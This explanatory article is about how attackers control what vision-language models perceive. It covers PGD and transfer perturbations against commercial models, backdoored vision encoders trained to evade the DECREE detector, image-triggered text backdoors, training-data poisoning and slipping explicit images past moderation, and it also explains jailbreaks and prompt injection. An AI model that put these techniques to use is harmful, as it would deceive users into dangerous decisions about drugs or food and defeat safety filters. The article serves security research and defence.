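# Safety reasoning over images when an attacker controls what the model perceives

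## How does a model reason about the safety of an image?

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train some of these models to reason in writing about safety before they answer. The model goes over a written policy, works out which rules apply to the request, and answers accordingly. If the request includes an image, the model can apply the rules to it only after a separate part of the model has supplied a description of the image. An attacker can interfere at this step. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, note that image classifiers with superhuman accuracy on standard tests still fail on images altered by imperceptible amounts. Whether a model can notice or correct such a misperception by reasoning step by step over a policy depends first on what information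 about the image reaches that reasoning.

### From pixels to an answer

An image enters the model as a grid of numbers that give the colour of each pixel. A neural network called the vision encoder turns this grid into a list of vectors, known as the image's representation or embedding. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the usual design, in which the encoder cuts the image into patches, gives each patch a vector, and refines the vectors by self-attention, an operation that updates each vector using information from the others. A smaller network, the projector, then converts the embedding into visual tokens, which have the format the language model uses for pieces of text.

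In the open-weight Qwen3-VL models, a two-layer projector compresses each two-by-two block of encoder vectors into a single visual token (Qwen, 2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that in Qwen's previous series, the patch vectors join the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token". The language model then processes the image much as it processes text.

The language model writes its output one token at a time. *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making these models cheaper to run, sets out the probability of an output Y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on:

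p(Y | Fᵛ, Fᵗ) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | Fᵛ, Fᵗ, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Fᵛ stands for the visual tokens and Fᵗ for the tokens of the user's text. The pixels do not appear on the right-hand side. In a reasoning model, Y begins with the chain of thought, which is the intermediate text the model writes before its final answer, and ends with that answer. A longer chain of thought gives later tokens more text to draw on, but the model produces all of that text from the same visual tokens and request.

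Some models separate the encoder and the language model less clearly. Qwen3-VL takes features from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the first three layers of the language model, which gives the language model more of the encoder's intermediate results. Other models have no separate encoder at all. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) trained matched families of models with and without one. In the encoder-free models, the early layers of the language model did the encoder's work, and the vectors for image patches diverged from their raw inputs much sooner than in the conventional design. Most current models still build on a pretrained encoder, but Chen and colleagues project that encoder-free models will match them at around 10²² operations of training compute, roughly a thousandth of what recent flagship models use. Encoder-free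 models perceive and reason within the same network, so it is harder to say where perception ends and reasoning begins.

### What deliberative alignment teaches

A model's specification is the set of written rules for what it should do, refuse or warn about. Older training methods used the specification only to label or rank examples, and the model had to infer the rules from those examples. *Deliberative alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) introduced a method that teaches a model the text of the specification and trains it to reason over that text before it answers.

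The procedure doesn't require humans to write or label any answers. It starts from a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. The developers take a set of prompts, each labelled with a safety category, and place the relevant part of the specification in front of each prompt. The model then writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A second model, the judge, has access to the specification and filters out poor examples. The developers then delete the specification from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompts, reasoning and answers. Because the rules are no longer in the prompt, the model has to learn the rules themselves as well as how to apply them. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers further prompts, the judge scores the answers against the specification, and training makes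 high-scoring behaviour more likely.

OpenAI later revised the scoring. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version used to train GPT-5, which multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1, to get the reward for an answer. An answer that clearly breaks the policy gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Both scores depend on the prompt and the final answer.

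This training rewards the model for finding the rule that covers a case and acting on it. In an example OpenAI highlights, a user asks for untraceable payment methods in a message disguised with ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, recognises the attempt to evade the policy, and refuses. It can recover the request because ROT13 preserves all the information in the original message. An image encoder under attack may not preserve the information the model needs to work out what the original image showed.

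Models reason about safety imperfectly even when the facts are in plain view. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, wrote specifications with objectives, rules, defaults and style guidelines, and told several open models to reason over them before answering text requests. They tested the models with PAIR, an automated method for writing prompts that get round a model's refusals. When given this instruction, the reasoning model Deepthought-8B saw the share of successful attacks fall from 84% to 56%, but the share rose from 44% to 78% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that models trained to reason about safety by learning from stronger models could still keep unsafe behaviour from before that training.

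All of this concerns how well a model judges a case, not how it gets the facts. Zaremba and colleagues, who also work at OpenAI, list four conditions for safe responses under attack: the model must separate the parts of its input, such as data and instructions; a specification must exist; the model must know it; and the model must be able to apply it to specific instances. They do not include correct perception of the instance. They compare the specification to the law and the model to a judge, and study whether judges do better with more time to think. But even a careful judge will reach the wrong verdict if all the evidence is forged.

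### Does the method cover images?

OpenAI's announcement of deliberative alignment contains only text examples and never mentions images, but models trained with the method do accept them. OpenAI (2024) reports in its o1 system card that the model takes images natively, which its predecessor o1-preview could not. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* describes two later models that use deliberative alignment to reason over safety policies and can crop or transform an image partway through a chain of thought. Researchers elsewhere have built training data for safety reasoning that refers explicitly to the image, including *MSR-Align* (2025).

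OpenAI also tests its models on images, but these tests measure whether a model refuses a bad request, not what happens when it misperceives the image. In the o1 tests, evaluators combined images and text to make requests that the policy disallows, and added harmless requests as a control. o1 responded safely to 96% of the disallowed requests, slightly below the 99% for the older GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. It complied with 96% of the harmless requests, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, so the improvement on images was that it refused fewer harmless requests. Nearly two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still describes its image tests as disallowed requests that combine text and images.

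Zaremba and colleagues gave manipulated images to a version of o1, but the task was to name the object in the picture, with no safety rule to apply.

### Where the attacker acts

Two lines of notation are enough to describe the setting:

z = f(x)

answer = R(z, question, specification)

Here x is the image, f is the vision encoder and projector, and z is their output representation. R is the language model, including any chain of thought. After deliberative alignment, the specification is stored in the model's weights and doesn't have to appear in the prompt, but it plays the same role as it would there.

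The attacker acts on the first line, either by changing the image x to a slightly different x′ that looks the same to a human, or by tampering with the encoder's weights so that f becomes f′. In both cases the encoder is compromised, meaning the attacker controls its output. The attacker does not change the question, the specification or the language model.

Suppose a photograph shows a bottle of poison, and a parent asks whether a child can drink the contents. The specification requires a warning about poisons, but the attacker has altered the photograph so that z describes a bottle of fruit juice. The model's chain of thought describes a bottle of juice, cites the rule about poisons, and concludes that no warning is needed because juice is not a poison. The model then answers that the drink is fine. It has applied the rule correctly, but its answer could kill the child. Someone who checked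 the chain of thought against the specification without looking at the photograph would find no mistake.

Reasoning cannot help if the altered photograph of the poison produces exactly the same z as a genuine photograph of juice. R then receives identical inputs in both cases, so its answers must follow the same probability distribution. Any chain of thought that would protect the child from the poison would be just as likely to appear for the real juice. In practice, attacks seldom achieve an exact match, so z may keep some trace of the poison or of the tampering. Cropping the image does not solve the problem by itself, because the crop goes through the same encoder, but the attacker then has to fool the encoder on the crop as well.

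### Misperception, jailbreak and prompt injection

The bottle also helps to separate a misperception, where z describes something other than what the image shows a human, from two better-known attacks.

OpenAI defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to circumvent a model's refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. A jailbreaker would leave the photograph unchanged and try to get the model to help despite what it shows. He might ask how to get somebody to drink the poison and insist that the question is for a novel. The model correctly perceives a poison and has been trained to refuse such requests, but it complies anyway.

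Prompt injection works through instructions that the model should not follow. OpenAI calls it direct when a user tries to override developer or system instructions, and indirect when the instructions are in third-party content, such as a web page the model reads for the user. For example, an attacker could print on a bottle's label that any AI system must describe the contents as safe. The model may read every word correctly and still go wrong because it follows the label's instruction.

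Developers can defend against manipulative arguments and injected instructions by training the model to keep to its rules and distrust orders from strangers. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect injections in an internal automated test, up from 96.23%. This is strong evidence that the model resists injected orders, but very little evidence about misperception, because a photograph of poison that the model perceives as juice contains no order to resist or argument to reject. A single attack can combine misperception with injection, since an image can carry a hidden instruction through the same encoder. When a model fails, it is still worth checking whether it had the facts wrong, because better judgement won't help a model that already reasons soundly from false facts.

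### Detecting a false perception and recovering the true one

Deliberation might protect a model against such attacks in two ways. The model might detect that its perception is false, by concluding that z probably does not describe the image, or it might correct the perception, by working out that the bottle contains poison. Correction needs more information than detection. If a parent mentions that the bottle stood next to the weedkiller, the model has a reason to doubt that it contains juice, but the remark does not identify the liquid.

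Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, shows how hard both tasks are. Take just two possibilities, poison and juice, and assume that the question affects z only through what is in the bottle. Then:

P(poison | z, question) / P(juice | z, question) = [P(z | poison) / P(z | juice)] × [P(poison | question) / P(juice | question)]

Suppose the encoder represents one poison bottle in a thousand exactly as it would represent juice, whether because of an attack or an ordinary error. The first ratio on the right is then 1/1000. If the remark about the weedkiller makes poison ten times as likely as juice before the model considers the image, the odds of poison after it does are 1 to 100. With these invented numbers, an ideal reasoner would still conclude that the bottle probably holds juice. If it held poison, the reasoner's error would come from trusting an encoder that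 is nearly always right. If z also carried some trace fifty times as common in disguised poison as in real juice, the odds of poison would rise to 1 to 2.

A model can act safely without concluding that an image shows poison. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance of poisoning a child is reason enough to tell the parent to read the label first. Detecting that an image may have been manipulated can therefore be valuable even when the model can't recover the true content, as long as it has a safe response, such as asking for a second photograph or declining to rely on the image. The drawback is false alarms, which can be frequent. GPT-4o refused about half the harmless requests in OpenAI's image test, and people would soon stop using a model that suspected every carton of juice. When the task requires the true content, as when a doctor asks which drug is in the picture, a model that has only detected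 the problem can hand the case back to the doctor but can't answer the question.

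## How can an attacker decide what the model sees?

An attacker who wants a model to perceive juice in a photograph of poison can alter either the photograph or the model's encoder. Public software is enough to alter the photograph, and researchers have misled commercial models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI this way. Altering the encoder is harder because the attacker has to get a tampered version into the model before people start using it, but it gives the attacker nearly complete control over what the model perceives in any image that carries the attacker's mark.

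### Matching the representation of another image

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels that an attacker computes to change what a model perceives. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks on models that combine text with other inputs, 58 of which involve images or video. An untargeted attack succeeds if the output is wrong in any way, whereas a targeted attack must produce an output the attacker chose. Making a model see poison as juice takes a targeted attack, because a model that saw only a meaningless blur might well ask for a better photograph.

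The simplest targeted attack aims at the representation and leaves the language model alone. The attacker picks a source image x for people to look at and a target image t for the model to perceive. He then searches for an altered image x′ that solves this problem:

maximise sim(f(x′), f(t))

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

Here f is the encoder, and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed to any of a pixel's three colour values. These range from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. The target can also be a phrase if the encoder belongs to a system such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar representations.

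The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. A program calculates how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the similarity between the image's representation and the target's, then moves every value a little in the direction that increases the similarity. If a value has changed by more than the allowed amount, the program moves it back to the limit. It repeats these steps until the two representations are close.

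PGD needs the encoder's weights to make this calculation. An attack that uses the attacked model's weights is called a white-box attack, and one that doesn't is called a black-box attack. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, ran white-box attacks on four open models using only the encoder, which held between 1.6% and 18% of each model's parameters. They paired 1,000 photographs with random targets, had each model describe the altered image in one sentence, and used a separate language model to judge whether the description fitted the target. Success rates ranged from about 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision to as much as 47% on Granite-Vision. When the aim was only to make the description wrong, the attack succeeded at least 93% of the time on every model.

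It is much easier to stop a model from recognizing what an image shows than to make it see something the attacker chose, at least when source and target have nothing in common. The smallest perturbation budget in these tests, 0.05 (about 13/255), is larger than many other studies allow. The results still show that an attacker can change what the language model reports without understanding or even loading that model.

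### Why a perturbation carries over to closed models

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the weights of their commercial models. An attacker can get round this by computing the perturbation on public encoders and sending the finished image to the closed model. This is a transfer attack. It usually involves several public encoders f₁, f₂ and so on, and maximises the sum of their similarities:

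sim(f₁(x′), f₁(t)) + sim(f₂(x′), f₂(t)) + …

Optimizing the sum favors changes that push all the encoders towards the target, and these changes are more likely to affect an encoder the attacker has never had access to.

Transfer is the observed tendency of perturbations computed on one model to fool independently trained models with similar features, as described in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026), a paper on attacks against the memory of AI agents. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how similar such features are. They gave 1,000 captioned photographs to two public CLIP encoders and the encoders of two other vision-language models, then compared which photographs each encoder placed close together. The later layers, which represent a picture's content more than its colours and edges, were markedly similar across the models. Encoders trained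 on similar pictures and captions seem to arrange what they depict in similar ways, so a perturbation that pushes an image towards "juice" in one encoder often does the same in another.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich, provides more visible evidence. The researchers started with random noise instead of a photograph and altered it to match CLIP's representation of the phrase "Elon Musk is smoking". The resulting image contained a recognisable figure with a cigarette and fragments of the words. When they gave it to xAI's Grok 4.2 as the basis for a new picture, the model produced a realistic image of Musk smoking. The changes to the noise had apparently formed a crude picture of the concept that a different company's model could interpret.

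This also explains why misperceptions transfer between models better than image-based jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues note that earlier work found jailbreak images unreliable across models. A jailbreak image has to trigger a specific response from a specific language model, whereas an image meant to be misperceived only has to resemble something that most encoders represent similarly.

The resemblance has limits. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), which studies attacks on shopping agents, reports a small test in which the success rate was 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on the closely related EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The paper treats these figures as preliminary. They suggest that each perturbation partly exploits peculiarities of the encoder it was made on, and that using an unusual encoder reduces the risk but does not remove it.

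### The perception oracle

Zhang and colleagues begin with an imaginary attacker, the perception oracle, who has unlimited control over what the model perceives. The oracle shows people one image and the model a completely different one, and in some settings also chooses the question. The model then answers honestly and within its policy about the image it received. In the earlier notation, the oracle replaces f(x) with exactly f(t), the case where no chain of thought can help.

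The oracle sets an upper bound on real attacks, since a perturbation can at most make the model respond as if it had been given another image. Some goals are out of reach even for the oracle. For example, if a user asks Grok, which can search current news, who died today, no image would make "Elon Musk" an honest answer. But an attacker who also writes the question can post an image of a headline about an unnamed billionaire's death, altered so that the model perceives a portrait of Musk, and ask "who is it?" The model names Musk, and readers, who see the headline, wrongly conclude that he has died.

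Knowledge from outside the image therefore limits the attacker only if the question leads the model to use it. When a parent asks whether a child can drink what is in the bottle, the model has almost nothing to compare with the picture, so the attacker can make it give false reassurance without changing the question.

### Results on commercial models

Zhang and colleagues approximated the oracle by running ordinary PGD on public CLIP encoders. They chose a simple, well-known method to show how little skill an attacker needs. The perturbation budget was usually 8/255. The table gives their main results for seven models, with a dash where they report no test.

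| Model | Altered historical photographs judged fake | Roaccutane judged safe in pregnancy | Named the person the attacker chose | Failed to name the real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 5 of 5 answers | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 5 of 5 answers | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | 5 of 5 answers | declines to identify people | declines to identify people |
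| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 5 of 5 answers | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 5 of 5 answers | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | recognised the drug and warned | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – | – |

The historical test used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the attacks of September 11, the selection of Hungarian Jews at Auschwitz and the surrender of Japan in 1945. The researchers altered each photograph to match the phrase "fake news" and asked each model five times whether it was authentic. For seven of the eight photographs, every model answered wrongly at least once.

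These percentages may overstate how often the models misperceived the events. The attack really had altered the photographs, and one answer the study presents as a success describes the moon landing picture as "altered / synthetic". A model could say this because it perceived something like the words "fake news" or because it noticed the noise the attack had added, and the scoring counts both as successes.

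The drug test is closer to the poison bottle case and has no such ambiguity. Roaccutane is an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects. The researchers altered a photograph of its package so that its representation matched that of Natalben, a supplement for pregnant women, then asked whether the medicine was safe to take during pregnancy. Five of the six models in the table answered yes every time. So did ChatGPT running GPT-5.4 in its thinking mode, which reasons before it answers. The repeated trials show that the effect is stable, but they all used one altered photograph, so they don't establish how often the attack would work on other medicines.

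The same method can make a model mistake a safe product for a dangerous one. When the researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, to match Roaccutane, Grok warned of serious harm to the baby. Grok also approved a death cap mushroom disguised as an edible oyster mushroom and supplied a recipe for a pufferfish disguised as rockfish.

The researchers tested identities on a proper sample of 90 pairings, altering photographs of ten public figures to match each of the other nine. Hiding who was in the picture nearly always worked, while making the model name a particular other person worked between a fifth and just over half of the time. This gap, shown in the last two columns of the table, fits what Zini and colleagues found on open models. Some of the failures in the last column may be refusals or vague answers, which do less harm than a false name.

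Models sometimes misidentified a person even when the image included the person's printed name. In one test, the researchers altered a screenshot of a newspaper report on the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki so that it matched a photograph of Musk. The report's text named Ahn, but when asked who the person in the article was, every model except Llama 4 Maverick answered Musk in every attempt. These models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which had declined to name anyone in a similar test with a report of an arrest.

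Altered images also changed the models' shopping advice. All the models preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one until the researchers altered the cheaper watch's picture to match a Rolex. Then they all recommended the cheaper watch. On a page of search results, the browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended a watch made of candy because the researchers had altered its picture to match an Apple Watch.

Zhang and colleagues also got prohibited images past content moderation. Two commercial detectors had flagged a set of explicit images with average confidence above 98%, but classified the altered versions as neutral. Three image generators that had refused to edit any of the originals accepted 70% to 100% of requests to edit the altered versions, depending on the generator and the target. A rule against editing pictures of public figures failed for 86 of 100 altered images. In these cases the finished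 pictures generally still showed the original subject. The researchers suggest that the safety check relied on the false representation while the image generator worked from the visible content.

### Searching for the image and comparing it with the original

An agent that doubts an image might check it with reverse image search, which takes an image and returns similar ones from the web. Zhang and colleagues tested this. Google returned results about Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump, and Google, Yandex and Bing all returned generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. The perturbation had transferred to the search engines, and a screenshot of an altered image was enough to mislead them. A second check helps only if it uses a system that the same perturbation does not fool, or evidence other than the image.

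Another experiment showed models a computer-generated image of a woman beside a copy that the researchers had altered to match a man. The two looked nearly the same to a human. Claude Opus 4.6 described two people of different genders, and Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT gave similar answers. When the researchers then asked which picture had been manipulated, all the models chose correctly and pointed to visible noise, but they still did not connect the altered picture with the original.

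The models could detect the tampering but could not correct their perception. They also detected it only after being told that one of the two pictures was manipulated. Choosing between two pictures is much easier than noticing that a single picture has been manipulated, so this result is no reason to expect a model to become suspicious unprompted.

### What limits the attack

Readable text is the attacker's main obstacle, because the models are good at reading. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photographs in the news reports and left the text alone, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they altered the whole screenshot, but failed again if the user asked what the article said about the person, because the model then read the headline, looked up the article and gave the right name. Attacks on the drug packages, which are covered in print, needed a perturbation budget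 of 32/255, four times the usual one.

A larger budget makes the perturbation easier for people to notice. Even at 8/255, some altered images have visible patterns, particularly at high resolution. At 4/255, the identity attack almost never produced the chosen name, although the same budget was enough to make most models prefer a Samsung watch to an Apple Watch disguised as candy. The researchers made no special effort to hide the patterns, so a more careful attacker might make them less visible. They suspect that perturbations that transfer well will be somewhat visible, since they work by adding features that resemble the target.

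Long answers can also expose the attack. In the Tylenol example, Grok's full reply explained the dangers of Roaccutane by name, and a user holding a box of Tylenol could notice the mismatch. When asked for a single sentence, Grok omitted the explanation but still gave the false warning. For the same reason, a chain of thought that names what the model perceives may protect users even if it does not help the model resist the attack. This works only if the user can read the reasoning and knows what the picture shows. A forager who asks about a death cap does not know which mushroom it is, so the words "oyster mushroom" would only reassure him.

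Zhang and colleagues chose many of their sources and targets by hand, which probably makes the individual examples look more effective than an arbitrary attack would be. But real attackers can also choose, and they can test an image on a private account and publish it only if it works. The researchers therefore regard their success rates as lower bounds.

### Stronger attacks and newer models

Later work by Nie and colleagues supports that view. They compared their own attack with an earlier one on the same commercial models, using the same public encoders. The success rate rose from 29.1% to 77.2% on GPT-5.4, from 42.8% to 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and from 38.2% to 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Their attack averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, and in one case a single altered image led six of those models to describe the market scene the attackers had chosen. A low success rate may therefore be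 due more to a weak attack than to a robust model.

More recent models can also be fooled. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows how GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded to altered images submitted through their normal web pages. All three described a panda as a dog, and a pizza as elephants in their natural surroundings. When a bird was altered to match a pair of scissors, the descriptions shifted only towards metallic or scissor-like features. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the models fail. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports an attack that outperformed earlier ones on both open and closed models.

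*On Success and Simplicity* (2026) offers some evidence of progress. It asked small commercial models whether altered pictures matched their captions, and found OpenAI's GPT-5 series more robust than the GPT-4.1 series. The perturbations came from ALBEF, an older public model, so the difference could mean that the newer encoders are more robust or only that they have less in common with ALBEF. Given how much Nie and colleagues gained from a better attack, resistance to one family of perturbations is weak evidence of resistance to the next.

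### Backdoored encoders

An attacker can alter the encoder instead of tailoring each image to it. Good encoders are expensive to train, so developers often download a published one and build a new model around it without changing its weights. The open model LLaVA does this with a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 does it with one called EVA. Anyone who persuades developers to download a tampered encoder can affect every model they build on it.

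A backdoored encoder behaves normally until an image contains the attacker's trigger. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, introduced a method called BadVision, whose trigger is a faint perturbation that works on any image. They start from a clean encoder f and train an altered version f′ to meet three conditions:

f′(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary images x

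f′(x + Δ) ≈ f(t) for any image x that carries the trigger Δ

f′(x + δ) ≈ f(x + δ) for other perturbations δ

The first condition keeps the encoder useful, and the second makes every triggered image look like the target t. The third trains the encoder to ignore perturbations that resemble the trigger but aren't the real one. Liu and Zhang compute the trigger before changing the weights, choosing a pattern that already pushes the clean encoder's output towards the target. The weights then need only a slight adjustment, which does less damage to normal performance.

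Developers usually judge an encoder by building a model on it and running standard tests. These tests use clean images, on which the first condition makes f′ behave almost exactly like f. Testers wouldn't find the trigger by trying random patterns either. An image for LLaVA's encoder has 336 × 336 pixels with three colour values each, and each value can change by up to eight steps in either direction. That allows 17³³⁸⁶⁸⁸ different patterns, a number with more than 400,000 digits. Patterns very close to the trigger may also work, but they are still too rare to find by chance.

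Liu and Zhang made two versions of the backdoor. The untargeted version destroys the model's perception when the trigger is present. They measured its effect on COCO, a standard set of photographs with human-written captions, using a score that rises as the model's captions get closer to the human ones. On clean images, LLaVA scored 91.2 with the original encoder and 95.6 with the backdoored one, so a developer who compared the two on clean images would have preferred the backdoored encoder. With the trigger, the score fell to 2.4.

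With the targeted version, 98% to 100% of triggered images produced a caption containing the main subject of the attacker's target. LLaVA described a bus, an aeroplane and a martial arts class all as a painting of the Mona Lisa. LLaVA's COCO score was 86.6 on clean images and 1.6 on triggered ones, and the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% across eight tests. The targeted version was slightly easier to notice because it lowered LLaVA's scores by four to five points on two captioning tests and by just under four on a third. Scores fell by less than one point on the five tests that used questions.

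The backdoor also worked, without further training, in a larger version of LLaVA that used the same encoder. When Liu and Zhang trained the backdoored encoder further on 30,000 clean images, as a cautious developer might, the attack still succeeded about 94% of the time.

One of their examples shows how the false perception leads to bad advice. A driver asks LLaVA whether he can keep his speed, and the photograph shows vehicles waiting at a red light. With a clean encoder, the model tells him to slow down because of the light. With the backdoor active, it perceives the attacker's target, an open road lined with trees, and tells him he can keep his speed. It also tells him he can turn left because the road is clear. These answers are consistent with each other and with sensible driving rules.

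DECREE, which Liu and Zhang describe as the only backdoor detector suitable for their setting, searches for a small pattern that makes an encoder give many different images nearly the same representation. It reports the pattern's size as a fraction of the largest possible change and treats a value below 0.1 as a sign of a backdoor. An older attack, BadEncoder, fell below this threshold. The targeted BadVision encoder scored 0.220 on CLIP, almost the same as the clean encoder's 0.223, and the untargeted version scored 0.157. Without the third training condition, the targeted score was 0.051, which DECREE would have caught. The attackers knew how DECREE worked and trained against it, so a different detector might still succeed.

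The method's main practical weakness is its trigger. Liu and Zhang acknowledge that images often change as they spread online, which may destroy the trigger pattern. They also tested only LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which are old and small by current standards. The method doesn't depend on the size of the language model, but an outside attacker would have no obvious way to use it against a company that trains its own encoder and guards the weights.

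### Backdoors that an image can trigger without a tampered encoder

Inspecting the vision encoder is not enough to rule out a backdoor. In *Under the Skin*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied models with a backdoor in the language model that responds to a word in the user's text. The word might make the model refuse a harmless request, for example. They activated the backdoor with a picture, without putting the trigger word in the text or changing the vision encoder.

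This works because many models treat visual tokens just like words. Suppose the trigger word has the vector τ. The attacker alters the image until one of its visual tokens comes close to τ, and the language model reacts much as if the user had typed the word. Someone who controls only an image can therefore exploit a weakness planted through text. The model need not misperceive the image in the sense used here, since the rest of the representation can still describe the picture correctly.

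Wang and colleagues tested 13 open models with 16 combinations of trigger and behaviour. They scored each result by comparing the effect of the image with that of the original word:

relative improvement = (success with image − success with no trigger) / (success with word − success with no trigger)

A score of 1 means the image worked as well as the word. Most scores were above zero and several were above 1. Producing a suitable photograph was less reliable. In a test of eight models with 100 photographs each, the method found no working trigger for three models and worked on only 4 of the photographs for two others. For the remaining three, it worked on 48, 83 and all 100. The attacker must also know the original trigger and have the model's full weights, which rules out most closed systems. Early results suggest that models which process images and text through separate channels are harder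 to attack this way.

An attacker can also use a mismatch between the question and the picture as the trigger, with no unusual pixels or trigger words. Zhong, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation*, planted backdoors by adding mismatched examples to the training data. Asking the trained model about something red when the picture showed a white curtain then set off the attacker's chosen response. The attack succeeded more than 98% of the time on average across four models, and it remained effective when only 1% of the training examples were poisoned. The model has to perceive the picture correctly to detect the mismatch, so better perception would not prevent the attack.

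### What each attack requires and what it leaves behind

The attacks place very different demands on the attacker, and an investigator would have to look for their traces in different places.

| Attack | What the attacker needs in advance | What has to happen at the time of use | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered image (Zhang and colleagues) | Public encoders that resemble the model's own | The model receives an image altered for that purpose | Faint patterns in the image, none in the model |
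| Backdoored encoder (Liu and Zhang) | The weights of an encoder, and developers who adopt the altered copy | The model receives any image with the trigger | Changed encoder weights, and a faint pattern in the image |
| Text backdoor triggered by an image (Wang and colleagues) | A backdoored model, its weights and its trigger word | The model receives an image altered to imitate the word | Changed weights outside the encoder, and a pattern in the image |
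| Poisoned training data (Zhong and colleagues) | A way to add examples to the training data | A user asks a question that doesn't match the picture | Mismatched examples in the data, and changed weights |

Altered images are the most realistic threat to a closed commercial model, because the attacker needs no access to the company. However, the attacker must compute a new perturbation for each image, and some will fail. A backdoor takes more preparation but is much more dependable. Liu and Zhang measured the difference by computing a single perturbation for all images, with the same perturbation budget as their trigger, and applying it to encoders without the backdoor. It produced the target caption for between 10% and 53% of images on CLIP, depending on the test set, and for at most 3% on EVA. The backdoor did so for at least 98% of images on both.

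The traces also last for different lengths of time. An altered photograph leaves no trace in the model after it answers, though someone who has the original photograph can compare the two. A backdoor stays in the weights, and comparing them with the original publisher's file would reveal the change. If the publisher planted the backdoor, there is no clean file to compare. A user who sees only the model's answer has none of this evidence.

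The forged representation also doesn't match the target exactly. Even with control of the encoder's weights, Liu and Zhang achieved an average similarity between triggered images and the target of about 0.85 on CLIP and 0.76 on EVA, where 1 is a perfect match.

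## What does a corrupted representation still reveal?

A forged representation z seldom matches its target exactly, so it may still contain some information about the real picture. How much a chain of thought can learn from z depends on what information survives and whether any practical computation can extract it.

### The information limit

Let T be the true object in a photograph, either disguised poison or real juice, and let C be everything the model writes, from the start of its chain of thought to the end of its answer. The model produces C from z, the question and its own weights. If the question gives no clue to T, a basic theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality applies:

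I(T; C) ≤ I(T; z)

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The chain of thought contains no more information about the object than z does, however long it is. If disguised poison and real juice always produce the same z, as they would under the perception oracle, both sides are zero.

A similar limit applies when the match is close but not exact. Let d be the total variation distance between the representations of disguised poison and those of real juice. It is 0 when the two follow the same distribution and 1 when they never overlap. Any rule that raises an alarm on the basis of z then satisfies:

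P(alarm | disguised poison) − P(alarm | real juice) ≤ d

If d is 0.05, a model that wrongly warns about 2% of juice cartons can catch at most 7% of the disguised poisons. Better reasoning can bring the model closer to that limit but can't raise it.

*MIRL* (2026), a paper on training vision-language models by reinforcement learning, places the bottleneck later. It considers models that first describe an image in words and then reason from the description, and it argues, by analogy with the inequality, that the answer can contain no more information about the image than the description preserves. The analogy is loose because the language model can still consult the visual tokens after writing a poor description, so the strict limit is still at z.

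Information can also be lost without an attacker. *Position* (2025), which argues that these models in effect reason without vision, notes that the projector discards some of what the encoder extracts and that more computation on the text side won't recover it.

Reasoning can still help in two ways under the inequality. A chain of thought can make information already in z usable, as when a model decodes a ROT13 message. It can also combine z with other evidence w, such as a remark by the user, which raises the limit to I(T; z, w).

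### What an attack leaves behind

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, measured how completely an attack can replace one picture with another. They had full access to Qwen3-VL and pushed every visual token the language model receives towards the token in the same position of a target image. They attacked 469 pairs of photographs. In separate conversations, they then asked the model what the main object was, whether the target object was present, and whether the source object was present. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target, confirmed it was present and denied that the source was present.

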